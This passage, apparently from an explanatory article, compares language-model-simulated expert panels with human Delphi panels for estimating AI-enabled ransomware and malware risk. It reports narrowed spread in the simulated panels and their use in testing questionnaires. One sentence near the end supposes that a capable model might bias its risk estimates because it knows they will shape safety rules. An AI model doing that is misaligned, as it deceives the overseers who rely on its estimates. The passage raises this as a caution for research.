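| Human answers | 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% | 1%, 4%, 15%, 40%, 60% |
| Simulated answers | 14%, 15%, 15%, 16%, 16% | 23%, 24%, 24%, 24%, 25% |
| Average of each panel | 15.2% | 24% |
| Human standard deviation, points | 18.8 | 22.6 |
| Simulated standard deviation, points | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The simulated panel's average exactly matches the humans' average both times, but its answers show almost none of the humans' disagreement. Its answers also move slightly closer together in percentage points, while the humans' answers move apart.

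Real simulations show a similar narrowing of views. For their ransomware study, Murray and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security specialists and compared its estimates with those of nine human experts. The simulated probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but simulated quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the researchers combined all the estimates, the humans' figure for the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated one. The simulated specialists also varied less among themselves. This might reflect agreement, but it could equally mean that giving a model five personas doesn't produce five different ways of thinking.

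Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested this more directly by simulating whole Delphi studies, with language models as both experts and mediator. In their version of the ransomware study, the choice of language model affected the estimates more than the persona did. Different personas on the same language model gave estimates 2.4 percentage points apart on average, which shrank to 0.5 points after one round of anonymous feedback. The same persona on two different language models gave estimates 4.8 points apart before feedback and 4.4 points apart afterwards.

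Lorenz and Fritz's simulation of the earlier malware pilot shows that a simulated panel can agree closely with one human panel and still miss the disagreement between panels. The pilot's two human panels differed by 16.6 points on average. The simulated panel based on GPT-5.1 differed from one of them by only 5.0 points, so it must have differed from the other by at least 11.6. Lorenz and Fritz recommend using the first-round spread and the differences between language models as signs of uncertainty, instead of the final spread.

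Using AI systems to estimate how dangerous AI is is also circular. Jackson and colleagues point out that the estimators have the same basic design as the systems they assess. A more capable model might recognise that its answers will influence safety rules and bias those answers.

Simulated panels are more useful for testing a questionnaire before people see it. In the ransomware study, one question was about how much a victim pays. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays anything and a figure of $550,000 for those who do. The question was about the $550,000, but four of the five simulated experts on each language model multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, the GPT-5.1 panel came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI ability. An organiser who finds such an ambiguity can remove it before human experts read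 the question differently and appear to disagree.
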